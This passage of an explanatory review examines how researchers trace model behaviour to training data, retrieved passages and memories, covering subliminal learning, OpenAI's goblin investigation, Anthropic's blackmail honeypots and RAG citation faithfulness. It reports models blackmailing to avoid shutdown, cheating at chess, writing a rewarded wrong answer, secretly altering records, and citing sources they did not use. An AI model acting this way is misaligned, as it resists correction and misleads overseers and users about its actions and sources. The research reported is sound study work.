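The small loss of accuracy is the best evidence that models learn facts indirectly. If a model still picks the right answer after its developers remove every sentence they can find that links the two entities, it must be using something else. One possibility is a general tendency to answer "Paris" when asked for a capital. Sindlinger and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed Warsaw from the training text. Some models then correctly chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, apparently because Warsaw was no longer a competing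 answer.

The scoring also makes the influence methods look worse than they were. A sentence counted as a success only if it named both entities. But for rarer entities, the researchers had also removed sentences that named just one, so some of the sentences they counted as misses were among those whose removal made the model lose the fact.

However, some of the top-ranked sentences were probably ranked highly by mistake. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A dateline like this is unlikely to have taught the model more geography than ordinary sentences about Argentina did. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the division by gradient length, which TrackStar also uses, because it gives too much weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

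For grammar, many of the sentences without the property seem relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", since in both a later word has to agree with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments that suggest different conclusions about whether models learn this way. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and models still learned to accept them, with the help of related phrases. Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training text in sentences that gave only indirect evidence of how to use them, and the models failed to learn the pattern.

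The most direct test would be to remove the sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" as well, train a third model, and see whether it does worse. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't do this, so their results show that the methods find plausible indirect evidence, but not that the models depended on it. They also trained each model only once.

Suppose the sentences naming only Paris did influence the answer. They would help explain why the model says "Paris" rather than "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, but not why it says "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, because they make "Paris" more likely for both countries. Such a sentence can pass the contrast test for one question and fail it for the other, and a list of influential records doesn't show which question each record helps to answer.

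### Regions of a corpus and single documents

When single records are hard to interpret, adding up their scores may help. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found the scores of single documents too noisy for OLMo3-7B, so they sorted documents into 576 groups by topic and format and totalled each group's influence on several benchmarks. Reasoning about social situations and reasoning about science drew on clearly different parts of the training text. The difference was smaller for tests of knowledge in the same two areas.

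Matlin and colleagues then used machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to weaken what it learned from chosen records. Making the model forget high-scoring material from a topic such as literature hurt its social reasoning more than making it forget random material from the same topic. They call this partial causal validation, which seems right, because unlearning records is not the same as training without them. The effect also held in two other models with public data, but which topics mattered varied with the collection of training text.

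A result like this can be easier to understand than a list of documents. It makes sense that fiction would help a model predict how people react to each other. But the result explains an ability rather than any particular answer, so knowing that the shop's agent learned about customers partly from novels would not help the woman with the headphones.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested methods for finding the single document that supports a model's answer. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, and trained nine language models on them. Because the facts are invented, a model can hardly have learned them anywhere else. They then asked the models about the articles and checked whether each method could find the right article from the answer. Their tests included decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but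 left out or changed the facts needed for the answer.

The best existing search method placed a correct article, or a paraphrase of it, in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model the researchers trained to tell real sources from decoys raised this to 52.2%. Both figures are averages over ordinary questions and four kinds of disguised ones, such as questions buried in unrelated text.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier look for training documents that support the model's output, and treat whether those documents influenced it as a separate question. In their experiment, support and influence nearly coincide because they built the training text that way. In ordinary training text, hundreds of documents may state the same fact, so the best supporting document could be one that made no difference to the output.

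### Number lists that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, unlike in the cases above, a reader who examines the training records will find no connection between them and the model's answer. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on thousands of these lists, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the cat much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

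Other traits can pass from teacher to student in this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In the main experiments on both traits, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number as well as the numbers it chose, which makes the transfer stronger.

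Subliminal learning is an obvious test for influence methods because searching the training text for "cat" would find nothing, and these methods do not need the record and the behaviour to resemble each other. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three influence methods on three models, with three favourite animals for each model. They scored both whole lists and single tokens within them, then trained new students on the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring parts.

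EK-FAC, the curvature method that Grosse and colleagues used, worked well for dogs on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights. Training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on all of them. For elephants on the same model, students trained on high-scoring and low-scoring tokens were much more alike. Scores for whole lists were unreliable, and on OLMo-3-7B they were better than chance only for the dog. Weckbecker and colleagues could not find a consistent reason for these differences.

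In some cases, the tokens with the lowest scores produced about as much of the preference as those with the highest, while those in the middle produced none. In such cases, an investigator who deleted only the highest-scoring tokens would leave much of the cause in place.

A different method mostly did better at the level of tokens. Schrodi and colleagues had found that teachers with different favourite animals write nearly identical lists if they always choose their most probable next token. The lists differ only at scattered points, called divergence tokens, and hiding these from the student mostly prevents the transfer. Divergence tokens made up roughly 10% of the data in the tests by Weckbecker and colleagues. But finding them requires comparison teachers with other favourite animals, which an investigator who doesn't yet know what preference to look for may not have.

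### Why numbers carry a preference

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested two competing kinds of explanation for the link between a teacher model's love of cats and the numbers it writes. In the first, the link depends on meaning. The teacher might write more nines, for example, because people say that cats have nine lives. In the second, the link runs through accidental connections in the model's weights, which might, for example, be left over from the random values the weights had before training and would mean nothing outside that model.

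Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer of a preference from teacher to student became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. If meaningful associations carried the preference, the noise should have obscured them and weakened the transfer. This suggests that accidental connections help to carry the preference. But adding noise also creates new accidental connections, so the experiment shows only that they can help, not that they do so in an ordinary model. Hadley and Gultepe caution that the relationship may not be causal.

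The student has to start from the same model as the teacher, which is stronger evidence that the training records contain no readable lesson. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student that started from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting. A Nemotron student, which started from different weights, scored 9.5%, about the same as without the training, although it could learn the task when taught directly. If the answers contained a readable lesson about counting letters, the Nemotron student would probably have learned some of it too.

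Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They found that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector. It makes the teacher talk about cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to generate. The student is not trained on the talk about cats, but the easiest way for it to match the teacher's numbers is to learn a similar vector, which also produces the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the change along this direction in a trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared.

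This account also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, neither adding the vector to the original model nor training on the number lists produced a preference. But the account is probably incomplete. Hadley and Gultepe could not reproduce the effect by training a single vector on lists from teachers with an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that the best single vector for letter counting failed completely on counts larger than those in its training examples, while their best student got 11.1% of these right.

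Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Its rank, which the developer chooses, limits how complicated the change can be. In their experiments, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights.

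But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect without LoRA. The experiment used students to interpret the prompts for an image generator. With the prompt "My favorite animal.", students whose language-model weights were all updated in training increased the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students. This result comes from two students and one prompt, and the experiment used a different model, measured pictures rather than words, and had ten times as many number lists as the earlier ones. Still, the result makes "artefact" too strong a word. LoRA seems to make the effect easier to produce, and if a student was trained with LoRA, the number lists cause its preference whether or not the effect depends on LoRA.

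Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, each preceded by the same opening instruction. When they tested the student with that instruction, it named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers. Without the instruction, the figure was 12.9%, not much above the original model's 8.9%. An investigator who tested the student only without the instruction could easily conclude that the lists had almost no influence.

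### Applying the four tests

Like all training records, the number lists pass the access test.

The lists pass the dependence test only as a group. When Amjith and colleagues trained students on lists from a teacher that had been given no instruction, those students did not develop the internal shift towards the favourite that students of the instructed teacher showed. But experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, as *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes. Removing one list would almost certainly make no measurable difference, so the behaviour can't be traced to a single record.

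The result of the contrast test depends on the alternative. The lists explain why the student prefers cats to owls, since lists from an owl-loving teacher would have made it prefer owls. They may not explain why it loves cats rather than hating them. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on lists from teachers instructed to hate cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as the students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). For the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude did make a large difference, so the effect varies by trait. The student may not even acquire the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a teacher's numbers sometimes raised the probability of a related trait instead.

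The lists fail the intelligibility test because nobody can read "412, 533, 654" and see why it would make a model fond of cats. More expertise would not help, since the same numbers would have no effect on a model with different starting weights. The preference makes sense only in light of the instruction given to the teacher, which the student never received. The customer with the headphones could understand her refusal from the text of the note alone, but with subliminal learning a reader has to find out where the records came from.

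A developer who no longer knows where the lists came from could still discover what the student learned. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes in each LoRA student's weights with the directions that represent 12,688 English words in the original model. For 24 of 30 students, the best match was the exact name of the teacher's preferred animal or colour, and for the cat students it was "kitten". The developer would then have to find out which of the training sets came from a teacher that preferred cats.

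## What have developers learned by tracing unwanted behaviour to training data?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but a developer whose model misbehaves has only the behaviour to start from. AI companies and outside researchers have published several accounts of how they traced a fault back to its cause. Some accounts are much stronger than others, because only some investigators removed the suspected cause and retrained the model.

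### Goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts the investigation. After users complained that the new model was overfamiliar, staff checked its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when it was even bigger.

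The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The mentions should have been more evenly spread if the model had simply picked up an internet fashion. The Nerdy setting added an instruction to use language playfully, which could explain some of the difference, but could not easily explain why goblins became more common from one model to the next.

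OpenAI therefore looked at the reinforcement learning stage, in which software scores the model's answers. Staff compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, one score, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to be higher for the answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

That reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet the words also spread to answers without it. During training, their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, developers reused some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and the examples made goblins more common still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many records containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found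 mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In this account, no single document caused the goblin metaphors. If an investigator had taken one of GPT-5.5's goblin metaphors and ranked the fine-tuning records by their influence on it, the top of the list would probably have been full of earlier answers about goblins. That ranking would have been correct, but it would not have shown why there were so many of those answers. The reward explains that, and it would not have appeared in the ranking because it is a rule for scoring answers rather than a training record.

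The evidence for the loop is good but incomplete. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. This removed an instruction that triggered the habit but did not change the model's weights, so it did not test what had caused the habit in training. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The habit spreading through the fine-tuning data would explain this, although some other cause could have contributed. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that discouraged mentioning goblins.

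The evidence doesn't include results from a model trained without either the reward or the goblin-filled records. Even if such a model never mentioned a goblin, that result alone wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the reward and how much from filtering the records, because OpenAI made both changes.

### Blackmail

Anthropic tests its Claude models in honeypots, which are simulated situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In one, a model with access to company email learns that staff are about to shut it down, and that the man carrying out the plan is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time.

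Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer version of the same account, consider three possible causes:

- Anthropic's safety training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Training for other purposes, such as improving the model's skills, had generalised badly.
- The safety training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

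They now think the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model acts through tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. They say its expectations of AI characters most likely came from science fiction.

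Several experiments fit this explanation. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to that name. When Anthropic gave a smaller model a reduced, safety-focused version of its later training, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. This suggests that the safety training failed to remove the behaviour rather than creating it.

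Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on about 14 million tokens of newly generated stories about AIs that behave well. The model misbehaved significantly less afterwards, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave), reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

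Other kinds of training worked too. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of a model declining to misbehave in similar honeypots lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, with no honeypots. Three million tokens of this data lowered the rate as much as roughly 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, which brought it down to about 1%.

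### Does the cure prove the diagnosis?

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test. This result doesn't show where the blackmail came from, because more training on good behaviour might reduce it whatever the source. The new stories might have worked just as well if the model had learned blackmail from crime novels or news reports about politicians. Kutasov and colleagues added text to the model's training, but they do not report removing science fiction from the pretraining data and training again, which would test their suggestion most directly.

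The developers' case against the second explanation is also weaker than it appears. They argue that later training probably did not cause the misbehaviour, because the improvements survived reinforcement learning and even an untreated model improved during it. But those runs used only tasks that targeted harmlessness, which the developers had picked as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether training on other tasks, such as coding, had encouraged the misbehaviour.

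The evidence for a gap in safety training is better, because researchers tested it by changing the training data. They added tool descriptions to existing safety conversations and made the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) more varied. The model then improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant margin, even though it never needed the tools and the user's messages stayed the same. This may be enough for a developer deciding what to add next time, but it doesn't explain why the model chose blackmail over some other response to being shut down. The only explanation for that is still the suggestion about science fiction.

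Training can also remove a behaviour on the test without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero after it was trained on honeypots that resembled the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, was also trained on those honeypots. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog acknowledges the progress on blackmail but describes AI agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulations.

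### Removing the records and training again

Outside researchers can run the missing kind of experiment on models whose developers publish their training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Tülu 3. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model wrongly answered that he did not invent it.

Murray and colleagues traced faults like this with a tool that compares descriptions of text rather than gradients. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the fine-tuning data and ten of every response. Given a faulty answer, the tool then:

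1. picks out the features of the answer that make it faulty;
2. finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that match a feature most closely;
3. counts which features the prompts for those responses have in common;
4. reports the most common one that the faulty answer's own prompt also has.

The tool found, for instance, that Tülu 3 sometimes answers with unwanted computer code because the prompt uses elaborate words. About 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the training data come from a single coding dataset. Like OpenAI's comparison of rewards, this count shows only that two things occur together.

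Murray and colleagues investigated the lightning rod case further by training models on different amounts of the suspected data. One of Tülu 3's datasets teaches the model to push back against false assumptions. About 250 of its roughly 11,000 prompts ask questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the right response is that he didn't. Models trained on fewer of these examples rejected fewer true facts. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the examples had mostly added wrong rejections. Leaving out the rest of the dataset lowered the rate of wrong rejections further, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

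The same experiment shows why the success of Anthropic's fix does not prove that Anthropic identified the cause correctly. Murray and colleagues also tried keeping the 250 examples and adding others in which the model correctly confirms who invented something, which reduced the fault too. Someone who tried only this second fix would have reduced the fault without learning that the 250 examples had caused it.

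In their cleanest test, Murray and colleagues looked at Tülu 3's habit of ending two-part mathematics answers with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples share this pattern. When the researchers deleted the phrase but kept the mathematics, the model trained on the edited examples never used it. This rules out pretraining as the source and shows that the model learned the habit from the phrase itself rather than from something else about those examples.

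These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses. Later training stages, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some of Tülu 3's learned habits and weakened others in no clear pattern. The habits did not disappear, so it still makes sense to look for a cause in the fine-tuning data, but the size of an effect after supervised fine-tuning poorly predicts its size in the finished model.

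### Scoring data against a concept

Developers of other models may have no short list of suspect records to delete. The influence functions described earlier can produce such a list, but they usually start from the exact text of a single output, and much of that text may be irrelevant to the fault. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that recommends violent revenge in an answer that also mentions identity checks and privacy law. Standard influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

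Their alternative keeps the influence formula but changes $f$, the measurement taken on a model with weights $\theta$. Instead of the probability of a particular answer, Kowal and colleagues use

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x, \theta)$$

Here $a(x, \theta)$ is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity at one layer as it processes a text $x$. The vector $v$ is a direction in that activity that represents a concept, similar to the steering vectors in the subliminal learning research. The result estimates how much each training record strengthened the concept in the model's activity as it processes $x$. For the revenge answer and the concept "evil", the most influential groups of examples were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

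These themes are much easier to connect with the answer, partly because the investigator chose the concept of evil in advance. Retraining provides stronger evidence. Kowal and colleagues took four artificial datasets from earlier research, on political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each were good and half were bad in some way, such as code with security holes. They fine-tuned models on each dataset, scored the examples, and fine-tuned new models without the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples. A language model then rated the new models' answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

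Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the evil score in every setting, and the new method did better than standard influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring examples had the opposite effect. With the full set of code examples, the model Qwen2.5-7B had an evil score of about 1%. With the selected subset, its score was about 10%, although there were far fewer examples. (These are ratings, so they don't mean that one answer in ten was evil.)

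Finding especially harmful examples explains at most part of the jump from 1% to 10%. Half the full dataset was secure code, which probably diluted the effect of the insecure code, and a good selection would leave out most of the secure code. Comparing the selected subset with an equally large random sample of the insecure code would separate the two effects. Influence also depends on the model. The same code dataset produced no such misbehaviour in Llama 3.1-8B, so a record's influence score for one model does not necessarily apply to another.

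Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut that ignores gradients and measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while the full method took 1,170 seconds. The shortcut worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, where the harmful examples were wrong sums, which don't look evil even if training on many of them makes a model's answers worse in other ways.

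The shortcut did best on real data. Fine-tuning another Qwen model on a public collection of conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the model was fine-tuned on only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest, it still reached 67, with an evil score of 0.8. This is useful for choosing training data but less useful for explaining the problem, because discarding 95% of the conversations doesn't show which of them caused it.

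### Wrong labels and untranslated replies

Sometimes a trace leads to something close to a single faulty record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, and at one point blamed a demon for the error. The answer key used in training was wrong, and the model had received a higher reward for answering 48.

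Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with incorrect answer keys. It also looked inside the model and found that a component associated with saying "48" was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. The wrong key therefore gives an easily understood explanation of why the model wrote 48 rather than another wrong number. The system card doesn't describe correcting the key and retraining, but coincidence is unlikely because the key matches such a specific error.

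When researchers used a certain prompt format, an early version of Claude Opus 4 referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a company that exists only in a published experiment on AI deception. Anthropic believes the model had trained on transcripts released with that experiment. An early version of Opus 4.6 also mentioned the instructions but declined to follow them, so a training record can supply the content of an answer without determining what the model does with it.

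Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in other languages to messages entirely in English. One replied in Russian to a person who was drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. Well before the reply began, the tool's output described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that this kind of tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. The data contained prompts translated into English, paired with replies still in the original language. To predict those replies, a model had to infer the writer's original language from small oddities in the English.

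## Does a model use the records it retrieves or cites?

A memory record is much easier to test than a training record because an investigator can delete it and rerun the request. Tracing an answer to a record seems even simpler when the answer cites the record.

Many systems that answer questions from retrieved documents put a number after each sentence to indicate its source. As the refund case showed, a cited document may support a statement without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore set three conditions for a faithful citation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to a model's input.)

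- The system retrieved the document.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A citation fails the third condition if the model answered from what it already knew and then attached a document that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. They gave it questions along with five Wikipedia passages. When it cited a passage for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", they added that phrase to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence for the answer, so they took a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

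The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked the passage at random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when it was relevant but uncited. The 57% figure comes from the test condition most likely to produce such citations and doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, so Wallat and colleagues' conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too strong.

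*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. The researchers then pasted four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

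The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a fourth set that uses web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also asked how often the model would have cited the same passage without the four planted words. It would essentially never have done so, because the input would be identical to the original one and they ran the model without randomness, so it would repeat its original citations.

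This control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. That doesn't by itself show post-rationalisation, because the researchers had chosen the passages for being cited, so the rate without the planted words was 100%. The model cited them for the planted claim itself 11% to 20% of the time.

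The gap between 57% and 14% is largely unexplained. Wallat and colleagues counted only new answers that repeated the original phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. If the citation had not moved in any of the other answers, their highest rate would still be between 36% and 40%. The two experiments also used different models and different rules for choosing the planted words. Command R+ writes its answer first without citations and then with them, which may make it more likely to choose citations by matching words.

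Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the original model did. The third did so slightly more often on all four sets of questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only one. The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about seven percentage points and found none. This is unsurprising, since none of the rewards depended on the citations. However, the agents were trained to run their own searches, and the test gave them five fixed passages instead, so their citations might be better in normal use.

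### Was the first citation wrong?

If four stray words can change which passage a model cites, the citation is a poor guide to where the answer came from. The model may still have used the passage it cited first. It could have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him in both runs and then chosen a citation by looking for similar words. In that case, only the second citation was unfaithful by the definition above.

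Wallat and colleagues count a citation as unfaithful if adding irrelevant text changes the citation but not the answer. This doesn't follow from their definition of faithfulness, which concerns what caused the statement in the original run. They acknowledge that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces the answer.

Even the second citation is open to interpretation. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage contains some of the answer's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that one. They did not check by hand how often this reading is plausible. That reading seems weak in the Ledger case, because the pasted words break off before naming a role and the rest of the passage is about a cartoon.

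Planting an answer's words in an unrelated record tests how a model chooses its citations rather than how it arrives at its answers. If a shop's agent says that customers have thirty days to return a product and cites the returns policy, an investigator could paste "thirty days to return" into a leaflet about delivery and see whether the agent cites the leaflet instead. To learn whether the agent got the limit from the policy, the investigator would have to change the policy's limit to, say, forty days and see whether the answer changes.

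### How a citation forms inside a model

Some direct evidence indicates that a model can choose its citations partly separately from its answers. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question twice, once with a document that answers it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated document. After writing the answer, the model should open a citation in the first case and end the sentence in the second. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured how much this changed the preference for a citation.

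Much of the decision to cite the document depended on whether it named the same thing as the question. The question contained "Uganda" in both runs, but the model's activity at that word differed depending on whether the document also contained it. Copying this activity from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss expected for a model that cites a document because the answer came from it.

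Strengthening the components that favour citations by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed how often the answers were correct. This is good evidence that citing sources and answering correctly can rely on separate processes.

It is less clear whether they usually do. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their irrelevant documents also never mentioned the subject of the question, so the comparison was bound to pick out matching names. It can't show whether the model would cite a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The study covers one fairly small model, mostly with a single document in its input.

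### Changing the fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models rely on retrieved passages by changing the facts in them. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. When a number, usually a date, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of those passages.

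Excluding unclear cases, the share of answers that kept the original number ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama. Most answers followed the passages, even when the model could answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the false passages on 191 of these.

The results depend on how implausible the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B gave the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false one was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Abbas and colleagues accept that part of this effect is the model sensibly rejecting an impossible date. The largest Qwen model often repeated the false date but objected that the source looked wrong. An earlier version of the test mistakenly left the true dates in the passages' titles, which raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B gave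 the original date from 8.2% to 18.7%.

When the four larger models kept the original number, they still attached a citation 89% to 100% of the time, although that number no longer appeared in any of the passages. Software that judges whether a passage supports a claim was no better than chance at spotting these answers. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to a model answering from memory and picking citations that agree with its answer. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, when the passage and the model's knowledge agree. But in this experiment the passages gave a different number, so the software missed a contradiction that a careful reader would have caught.

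### Stored episodes and summaries

Agents that learn from experience retrieve memories but rarely cite them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents depend on the experience they retrieve. They covered four agent frameworks, 13 models and nine environments, including question answering, websites and the simulated household ALFWorld.

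Zhao and colleagues tested raw episodes, such as the shop's transcript, separately from summaries, such as the shop's note. They altered the retrieved episodes by emptying them, shuffling their steps or replacing them with episodes from unrelated tasks. They emptied or corrupted the summaries, or replaced them with unrelated statements or meaningless symbols.

| Task and model | Success with intact memory | With altered episodes | With altered summaries |
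|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-235B | 78.4% | 47.8% (unrelated episodes) | 77.6% (symbols) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B | 62% | 63–65% | 63–65% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 48% | 43–47% | 44–47% |

The ALFWorld results come from G-Memory, a framework for teams of agents. Out of 134 tasks, the agents completed 41 fewer with the unrelated episodes and one fewer with the symbols. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of the agents' own past episodes lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. The other two rows show results from question-answering tests, in which a model often needs neither the episodes nor the summaries.

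Altered summaries made little difference in many other settings. On HotpotQA, another question-answering test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with intact memory and between 47 and 56 with altered summaries. The test had only 100 questions, so differences of this size, including a modest benefit from good summaries, could easily be chance.

ReasoningBank is a framework that stores only summaries. On tasks in simulated websites, removing the summaries lowered success in all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with unrelated statements or symbols mostly had little effect and sometimes raised success slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents may benefit from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text in that position. This would be similar to the imagined case in which the headphones note causes a refusal through its length rather than its wording. An investigator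 who only deleted the summaries would have concluded that the agents were following the advice in them.

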